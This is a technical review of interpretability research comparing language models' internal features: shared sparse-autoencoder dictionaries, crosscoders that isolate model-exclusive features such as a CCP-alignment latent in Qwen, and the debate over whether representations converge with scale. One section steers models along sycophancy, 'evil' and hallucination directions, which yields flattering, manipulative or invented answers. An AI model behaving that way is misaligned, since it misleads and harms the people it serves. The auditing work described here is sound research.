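The four models also selected many of the same latents for individual tokens. Of the 128 that each model selected alone, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 by chance. Those 59 explained 72.5 percent of the variance, about nine tenths of what the full 128 explained.

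For the typical latent in the shared dictionary, the correlation between its activations in two models was 0.785 when each model selected latents on its own. Latents from dedicated dictionaries, each paired with its best match in another model's dictionary, had a correlation of only 0.428.

Much of that advantage comes from avoiding the instability of separate autoencoders. Two dedicated dictionaries for Qwen3, trained from different seeds, had a median best correlation of 0.770, compared with 0.450 for dictionaries of different models under the same conditions. By the rough subtraction used earlier for Pythia and Mamba, about 42 percent of the gap between 0.450 and a perfect match would appear even within one model.

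The remaining drop, from 0.770 to 0.450, is much larger than the drop from 0.806 to 0.681 that Wang and colleagues found when they replaced a second Pythia dictionary with Mamba's. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues also searched every layer for matches, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model. Either difference could explain much of the discrepancy.

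### Descriptions and effects

A common dictionary would save researchers a lot of work if a description written for one model also held for the others. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents, using an automatic system that scores descriptions. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four. But only 17 percent of the latents had such a description, and the average includes the models in which the description had already scored at least 0.9.

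In another test, the researchers obtained four descriptions of each latent, one from each model's most activating text. For 88 of 90 latents, all four descriptions named the same concept. The researchers had picked candidates partly for their high correlations between models, so this is evidence that the best-matched latents mean the same thing across models, but the 98 percent rate may not hold for the whole dictionary.

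The latents' effects agree less well. The researchers added a latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The lists for two models typically overlapped by 19 percent, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The 19 percent figure probably understates the agreement, since a latent for geological strata promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Still, Ognev and colleagues claim only partial agreement in function.

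### Adding models to a finished dictionary

The researchers then froze everything they had trained and added new models by fitting only an encoder and decoder for each. When they trained the dictionary on three of the original models and added the fourth afterwards, it explained on average 97.9 percent as much of the fourth model's variance as a dedicated dictionary did. The fourth model's latents also correlated with those of the other three as strongly as when the dictionary was trained on all four from the start.

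Less similar models attached to the shared dictionary about as well. On Qwen3.5-2B, where three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute, the shared dictionary reached 97.2 percent of the dedicated dictionary's performance. On Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, it reached 101 percent.

### How much of the sharing training creates

The training procedure may itself cause the models to share latents. All four must normally describe a token with the same 128 latents, so a latent that helps only one model takes a slot that could go to one that helps all four. The loss also penalises any latent whose values in one model are useless for reconstructing another. Ognev and colleagues accept that training directly optimises two of their three criteria, the choice of latents and the correlation of their activations. It doesn't optimise the third, agreement in meaning.

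Removing the cross-reconstruction loss from a smaller early version lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. The overlap between the 50 positions that most activated a latent in each of the four models also fell, from 20 to 10. Training still encouraged the remaining agreement, because the models had to use common latents.

Their main reply is that the agreement persists when each model selects alone. This does rule out one trivial explanation, that latents appear to agree only because the measurement forces all four models to use the same ones. It also isn't an automatic result of joint training. The universal autoencoder and SPARC both reward sharing, yet when Ognev and colleagues trained them on these language models, the median correlation with each model selecting alone was zero. (For SPARC, this was largely because some models used thousands of rare latents that Gemma never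 selected.)

But the encoders that select latents on their own in this test were trained to select the same ones. The test therefore can't show that each model would yield these latents without training for shared ones. If several sets of directions describe a model equally well, as the unstable latents in GPT-2 suggest, joint training can produce a set that also fits the other three models.

Training the dictionary can't add information that a model lacks. Each encoder takes only its own model's activations as input, and the researchers tested it on text that wasn't in its training data. If Gemma's activations didn't distinguish text about geology from other text, no encoder could make a geology latent in Gemma correlate with the one in Qwen3. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the four models encode many of the same properties in a form that a simple encoder can extract.

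The attached models strengthen this evidence because they had no influence on which latents the dictionary contains. However, their encoders learned from the original models' choices, and latents for single tokens might match even in a model with random weights. Attaching such a model would be a useful control. Ognev and colleagues' controls include shuffled latents and direct linear maps between models, but no untrained model.

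The models agree less closely when compared by the geometry of their decoder vectors. For latents that all four models use, the RSA score between models was 0.31, compared with zero after shuffling. This measure doesn't depend on which latents a model selects.

Another useful comparison would be a shared dictionary for several seeds of one architecture. If four families agreed as closely as four seeds under the same training objective, the difference between families would add little to the difference between seeds. Váradi and Kmetty took a step in this direction in July 2026. They used rotations to align the activations of BERT models (an older kind of language model from Google) from different seeds, then trained a joint autoencoder on them. *Features of SAEs are universal* found with Pythia that some such alignment is necessary. Ognev and colleagues' method needs no separate rotation,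 because each model's encoder and decoder can learn one.

### What the unexplained variance may hide

The shared dictionary leaves 19.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 16.9 percent for the dedicated ones. The difference of 2.8 points is a poor measure of how much of each model the others don't share, because explained variance gives very little weight to rare features. A feature that was active on one token in 10,000 and accounted for a tenth of the variance there would contribute 0.001 percent of the total, so 2.8 points could represent about 2,800 such features.

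The 16.9 percent that even dedicated dictionaries miss could include more model-specific features. A shared dictionary is especially likely to leave such features unexplained, because its objective rewards them least. Rare features are also hard to learn from 3.9 million training positions, which contain only about 39 examples of a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a related method. It maps the activations of several models into a common space and trains a single autoencoder there. The autoencoder left 13.2 to 14.5 percent of the variance unexplained for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, the models it was trained on, and 10.6 percent for OLMo, which was added later. These figures measure variance in the common space, not in each model's original activations, so they exclude anything the mapping discarded. OLMo may have scored best because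 its mapping kept mainly what the autoencoder could already describe.

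## Features found in one model family and not in another

A dictionary whose training favours shared latents is poorly suited to finding features that only one model represents. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) modified the crosscoder to look for such features. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The last of these is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. They wanted to list the features specific to a new model because these might reveal behaviour that no existing test covers.

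For each pair, they trained a crosscoder with 131,072 latents on the middle layers of both models, using 100 million aligned positions from web pages and chats.

### Reserving latents for each model

An ordinary crosscoder understates the differences between models because its latents compete to be active, as they do in the dictionary for four model families. Only about 200 can be active on each token, which favours latents that help reconstruct both models, since they reduce two errors instead of one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained such a crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had a direction in Qwen, typically about an eighth as long as their direction in Llama.

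Before training starts, the modified version reserves 5 percent of the dictionary's latents for Llama and 5 percent for Qwen, and leaves the other 90 percent for both. The crosscoder reconstructs Llama's activations from Llama's reserved latents and the shared ones, and does the same for Qwen. A latent reserved for Llama therefore has no direction in Qwen.

The researchers chose the 5 percent figure, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. A crosscoder trained on two copies of the same model would also have 5 percent of its latents reserved for each copy.

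One test used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were present in only one of two simulated models. The modified crosscoder found more of those 102 than the ordinary one did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed among the reserved latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because a safety auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature the crosscoder missed. On the real models, both designs explained 81.7 percent of the variance, so reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer either division into shared and exclusive latents.

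### The exclusivity score

To check whether a reserved latent is really exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether its effect survives a learned linear map into the other model. They fitted the map by model stitching, separately from the crosscoder, and scored each latent as follows:

1. They mapped the latent's direction from its own model into the other one.
2. They added the original direction to the first model's activations and the mapped direction to the second's, at strengths from 0 to 10, while the models answered open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
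3. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two models' changes in behaviour from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. They subtracted the rating from 6, so that 5 means most exclusive.

The comparison excluded latents that had no clear effect in their own model. Among the rest, a score of 5 was more common for reserved latents than for the ordinary crosscoder's most skewed latents.

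A high score can also mean that the map failed. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands, but its mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text became incoherent. The latent got the top score, though Qwen surely has a representation of islands. Other latents with the top score responded to hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and the Django web framework. The stitching map between two Gemma models failed in the same way for Greek.

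The formula in the paper's appendix may make such failures more common, because it adds the map's constant vector to every direction. A direction is a difference between activations, so the constant should cancel, and Chen and colleagues left it out when they transferred directions. If the paper's code follows the formula, every mapped direction contains the same irrelevant component, and features will look more model-specific than they are.

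### What the comparisons found

One of Qwen's reserved latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it responded to text about political dissent and human rights in China. When Jiralerspong and Bricken added its direction, Qwen's answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang moved towards the government's position. One of Llama's reserved latents was for American exceptionalism, and adding its direction turned balanced answers about the United States into claims of American superiority. Over 30 prompts for each feature, the effect was strong in the feature's own model and almost absent in the other. This contrast is informative only if they steered the other model with a mapped direction, because a reserved latent's own direction in that model is zero.

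The features seem to be specific to one country. When the researchers strengthened the American feature and asked Llama to describe India or Italy, it described the United States instead. But this took 5 to 10 times the highest activation seen in the training data, compared with half that activation for questions about America.

GPT-OSS had a ChatGPT identity feature and an unexpected copyright-refusal feature. Steering with the identity feature reliably made the model mention ChatGPT, but only at strengths that also made its text less coherent. The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment feature much like Qwen's, but this is only a partial replication because the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training.

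The researchers trained six crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, varying the seed and the share of reserved latents. The table lists the number of runs in which each feature appeared.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder (1 run) | 1 or 3 percent reserved (2 runs) | 5 percent reserved (3 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
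| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper reports American exceptionalism in two of three runs, or four of five when the runs with 1 and 3 percent reserved are included. It reports no repeats with other seeds for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model, so the evidence for the ChatGPT and copyright features comes from one run.

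Here, a feature counts as recurring if a latent with a similar description appears again, which is a looser test than matching activations. For instance, the latent counted as American exceptionalism in the 3 percent run responded to "political rhetoric and persuasive language patterns", especially strong claims about American politics and achievements. A feature's absence from one run is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, because ordinary autoencoders vary so much with the seed.

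### False exclusives

Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that most latents flagged as exclusive don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Each model had 6,553 reserved latents, and 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had descriptions that passed an automatic test. Claude picked out 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly important. Most of these concerned violence, hacking or sexual content, and many had a near duplicate among the other model's reserved latents. For example, both models had a supposedly exclusive latent for attempts to bypass safety rules.

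The researchers suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that training can reduce the error by using spare reserved latents for concepts that both models have, if a model has fewer than 6,553 features of its own.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, had already found false exclusives in the original type of crosscoder, which penalises activity. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and identified two causes:

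- In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty shortens the base direction to zero, and the concept ends up in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.
- In latent decoupling, a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model represents a concept that other latents already reconstruct in the base model. The penalty allows this because one shared latent costs the same as two separate ones. Some of the separate latents came in pairs, one for each model, with identical directions.

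To detect these cases, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. If f is the latent's activation, d its direction in the chat model and h the base model's activations, they found the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β·f·d − h‖²

and divided it by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the leftover error shows which of the two causes is responsible.

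Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only failed this test. A crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead of the penalty largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only latents responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests the model should refuse. About 40 percent were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

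Jiralerspong and Bricken also used BatchTopK, which should prevent shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents use up two of the limited number that can be active, but the near duplicates suggest that reserving latents reintroduces some decoupling. The β test can't resolve this for Llama and Qwen in its current form, because it applies a direction from one model directly to the other, and the two models' axes are unrelated.

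### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The DeepSeek model is dense, so it uses all its weights on every token. The two models also differ in training data, size and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this difference in architecture.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small dense model and a small mixture-of-experts model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Both had five layers and used the same number of weights per token. A crosscoder on the third layer found 18,940 shared latents (82 percent), 3,226 specific to the dense model (14 percent) and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model (4 percent). Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts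 model learns fewer features of its own than the dense model does.

Unlike the 5 percent above, these counts depend on training, but they also depend on the cut-off the researchers chose. They called a latent specific to one model if its direction in the other model was less than 60 percent as long, whereas Minder and colleagues required less than 20 percent. The lengths didn't fall into three clear groups, so a different cut-off would give different counts.

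Another problem with the shared count is that the researchers designated some latents as shared in advance and forced each to have the same direction in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but two models trained from scratch have no common axes. Many of the other shared latents had directions with low cosine similarity between the two models, as unrelated axes would produce. A few had nearly opposite directions, which is harder to explain. There was also no second dense model for comparison, so the seed could explain some or all of the asymmetry.

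### An exclusive representation or an exclusive concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that calling the CCP alignment feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the concept, perhaps across several directions or in a form that a linear map misses.

In one of the paper's exclusivity tests, Qwen3-8B described itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. The DeepSeek model compared with GPT-OSS is related to Qwen3-8B, so it probably also has some representation of being an OpenAI model, even though the crosscoder assigned the ChatGPT identity feature to GPT-OSS.

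In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested more systematically whether models represent a general concept of political sensitivity in China. Frank used 24 prompts on six sensitive topics and 24 matched controls, trained a linear classifier on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was 99.0 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 97.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 93.8 percent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

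The Microsoft model's score is slightly inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, accuracy was 83.3 percent for the Microsoft model and 96.7 percent for Qwen3-8B. Still, a model that doesn't follow the Chinese government's line can clearly represent which topics are sensitive. Frank also reports that political directions from one model had no meaning in another, but that would be true of any direction without a learned map between the models.

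### Moving character traits from Llama to Qwen

Some directions do carry over from Llama to Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with Llama directions for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination that they had found without the crosscoder. For each one, they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity, and added the result to Qwen's activations.

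| Trait | Highest cosine with one latent | Effect in Llama | Effect in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.38 | Flattery and excessive agreement | Flattery and excessive agreement |
| Evil | 0.35 | Dark, nihilistic answers | Manipulative, predatory answers |
| Hallucination | 0.26 | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

The low cosines show that no single latent captured a trait. The evil direction combined latents for sadistic violence, manipulation and fraud, among others. The latents closest to the hallucination direction were less obviously related to hallucination, and included ones for formal writing and satirical news.

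The evidence consists of example responses, without scores over many prompts or a control using ten random latents. It suggests that the two models have roughly corresponding directions for these traits, but it doesn't show that traits are more widely shared than political attitudes, because the researchers transferred the traits through the crosscoder's shared latents and the political features through the stitching map. A fair comparison would transfer both using both methods.

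### Pretraining or later training

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say where the exclusive features come from. They compared finished models, so a difference could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text, or from the later training that turns it into an assistant.

Directions for traits form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions for evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining and still worked in the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, which has a different tokenizer and data mix. If traits come from general text, it is unsurprising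 that Llama and Qwen represent them in corresponding ways.

There is less evidence about CCP alignment. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Naseh and colleagues found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models trained on its output. This suggests that later training can pass on the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how Qwen3-8B acquired it. The DeepSeek model in the crosscoder experiment could therefore have acquired its CCP feature from R1, Qwen's pretraining, or both.

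Even a clear change during later training wouldn't show that the concept was new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an older one that fine-tuning made active in new contexts. Frank's result with the Microsoft model makes it plausible that political sensitivity is such an older concept, since a model can evidently learn which topics are sensitive without learning to avoid them.

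The ChatGPT identity and copyright-refusal features seem to come from later training, when developers usually teach a model its name and rules, but no experiment has tested this. The origin of the American exceptionalism feature is less clear. Llama could have learned it from English-language text, but Qwen was also trained on a lot of it. Repeating the comparison on the base versions of Llama and Qwen would show which of these features exist before later training.

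## Similarity of whole representations as models grow

Researchers can also compare two models without breaking them into features. They run both models on the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. For example, "cat" and "dog" might be close together and far from "truck" in both models. This comparison doesn't use an autoencoder, so unstable latents can't affect the result.

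For n inputs, each model gives a table of n × n similarities:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the layer's activation list for input x. Rotating the layer's axes leaves every entry unchanged, and the table has the same size however wide the layer is. The models don't even need the same kind of input. A vision model can process photographs while a language model processes their captions, and each photograph corresponds to one caption.

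### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim about such tables in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the objects.

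Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence as models grow. First, the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to get close to it. Third, although a larger model could fit the same data in more ways, neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

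They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, records an event without losing information. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations a and b happened close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best solution satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. The right-hand side depends only on which events occur together, so it is the same for pictures and sentences. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, and a photograph can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps limit how similar the representations can become.

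In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another. But 49 of the models had the same small architecture and were trained on different images, some of them synthetic, so the weak models may have been dissimilar partly because of their training data.

The second piece of evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its similarities between captions agreed with a vision model's similarities between images. The highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

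### All distances or only the nearest neighbours

The dispute that followed turns on two ways of comparing the tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. It first subtracts averages from the two tables so that each row and column sums to zero, which gives K̄ and L̄, and then computes

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ·L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs. The score is 1 if the two centred tables are proportional.

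Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only the inputs closest to each one. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k inputs nearest to input i in the two models, the score is the average overlap:

mKNN = (1/n)·Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict for this purpose, because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

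A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose that two models each place six words along a line:

| Model | cat | dog | apple | pear | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But model A puts fruit between animals and vehicles, while model B puts vehicles between animals and fruit. For positions on a line, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is 0.11. Both measures would average 0.2 if we shuffled the words in model B at random, so the overall layouts agree less than they would by chance.

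mKNN also depends on k. With k = 2, it falls to 0.5, because every word has a different second neighbour in model A than in model B.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. This gives about 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs and 0.9 when it is eight times as large. The models in this debate have widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Real activations vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, so their chance scores are lower, but they still tend to rise with width. For mKNN, the chance score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

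The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, took the best score over all pairs of layers each time, and found the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of these scores exceeded. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is

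(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so most of the apparent global trend disappeared, while mKNN's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

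Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances between inputs would also agree on which are neighbours.

### Structure or geometry

CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities, while mKNN is local and does not use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that does not use distances, along with versions of both measures that do.

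Their global measure compares two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the proportion of links the two trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size. They also correlated closely with the mKNN scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

To include distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

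exp(−|log(D_A / D_B)| / t)

where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller t demands closer agreement. At t = 1, the scores kept 86 percent of their original value for neighbours and 83 percent for trees. At t = 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 percent, and at t = 0.01 about 6 percent. The increase with model size also became weaker. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

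The test is very strict at small t. At t = 0.01, a 10 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight almost to zero. The three results are roughly what one would expect if lengths typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. Whether that is a large disagreement depends on how much distances vary within each model.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) identified a more serious weakness in the evidence for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two trees can share many links even if the models agree only about nearest neighbours. In the six-word example, the trees share three of their five links, all within pairs, although the models disagree completely about how the pairs connect. On real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the shared links. The remaining links agreed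 more often than chance in almost all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. The tree measure therefore adds little to what mKNN had already shown.

### When the correction removes a trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration can hide a real global trend. The threshold τ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which needn't be the pair with the highest real score.

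Suppose the best CKA score is 0.50 for a small model and 0.60 for a large one, and the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are then 0.38 and 0.27, so similarity falls with size instead of rising. But if the large model's best layers have a threshold of 0.25 on their own, their calibrated score is 0.47 and similarity still rises.

Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families, averaged over 17 vision models.

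| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the original score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

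Their explanation doesn't account for LLaMA-1. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve its trend, but calibration reversed that trend too, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

Preprocessing may matter as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large activations before scaling each activation list to length 1. With clipping, BLOOMZ models had trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN at middle depth, after subtracting the chance score. Without it, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend (mKNN) survives calibration well, but it can still depend on whether activations are clipped.

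### How fine the agreement is

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute how much vision and language models agree even about which inputs are neighbours. Among only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours (about 1 percent of the set) may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, a vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks captions that name the same make of car.

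Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for vision and language stayed stable when the researchers increased k in proportion to the collection's size, so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent. On a collection of 1 million, the trend with language ability disappeared at k = 10 and returned at 1 percent.

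Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, since the tenth neighbour is closer in a larger set, which makes the test finer. This is largely compatible with Koepke and colleagues' account, and both papers found that agreement falls much less for some pairs of models than for others. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but mKNN hardly changed for four pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. These retrained models therefore agree about fine distinctions roughly as well as about coarse ones.

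Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to DINOv2 stopped rising with ability among recent models and levelled off. The upward trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion.

A further test on ImageNet photographs, with detailed captions written by an AI model, used RSA to compare how models rank the distances between inputs. Within a single category, agreement among six language models from different families was 0.94 to 0.98. Across all categories, agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of that between vision models. Longer captions stopped increasing this agreement after 100 to 250 words.

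Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. Within categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models. For category averages, it was about 84 percent. By this measure, vision and language models don't seem to match much worse on the details inside a category than on the coarse layout.

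The high scores between models that take the same kind of input are more relevant to universality among language models than the low scores between models that take different kinds. Most of the argument about scaling concerns pairs of a vision model and a language model, so it provides little evidence about whether two language models become more alike as they grow.

### Similar layouts with different features

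Even perfect agreement between whole layers wouldn't show that their features match. CKA and mKNN are both 1 between a layer and a rotated copy of it, though the individual neurons may hardly correlate. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same activations, so any whole-layer measure would be exactly 1, yet only 42 percent of the latents matched.

Whole-layer measures also give rare features little weight. A feature that occurs in one input in 10,000 would be absent from about 90 percent of 1,024-input samples. CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, and in the ImageNet test by Koepke and colleagues, three such directions accounted for 80 percent of its weight. Two models could differ in thousands of rare features without much effect on the score.

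Whole layers can also look different when the features are the same. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe each input by a list z of zeros and ones that records which attributes it has, such as "animal" or "red". Every model has the same z but its own strengths m and directions A:

f(x) = A·(z ∘ m) + noise

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between inputs x and y is roughly

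f(x)·f(y) ≈ Σ mᵢ(x)·mᵢ(y)

summed over the attributes that both inputs have. Inputs with many attributes in common are therefore close together in every model, but the exact distances depend on how strongly each model represents each attribute. This would produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found, with neighbours that agree and distances that don't.

In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that the latent activations of sparse autoencoders were often more similar between models than the original activations were. Similarity between models was also higher for common words than for rare ones, which fits the lower stability of rare latents. But the equation assumes that all models have the same attributes, so it shows only how shared features could produce these scores.

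There is also a philosophical objection to inferring shared concepts from similarity scores. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a state active for dogs may also be active for a horse in poor light, and correlation alone doesn't settle which it represents. They argue that researchers need to know how the rest of the system uses the state. The correlated detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies in *Zoom In* raise much the same problem, and comparing whole layers doesn't solve it.

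The possible rise in similarity with model size is compatible with the lower shared fractions in larger dictionaries, because the two results concern different changes. Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and enlarged the autoencoder, which can add latents for rarer or narrower properties. Each of these latents counts as much as a common one in the shared fraction but has little effect on a whole-layer measure.

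As models grow, the similarity of their whole representations could rise while the fraction of features they share falls. Suppose that two small models have 1,000 features each and share 800, which account for 85 percent of the variance in their activations. Two large models have 10,000 each and share 4,000, which account for 95 percent. The shared fraction falls from 80 to 40 percent, but the large models have more of their activity in common. Dravid and colleagues found a similar pattern in neurons, where the number of matches grew with model size while the matched fraction fell. They did not measure whole-layer similarity in the same models, so whether the two trends occur together remains untested.
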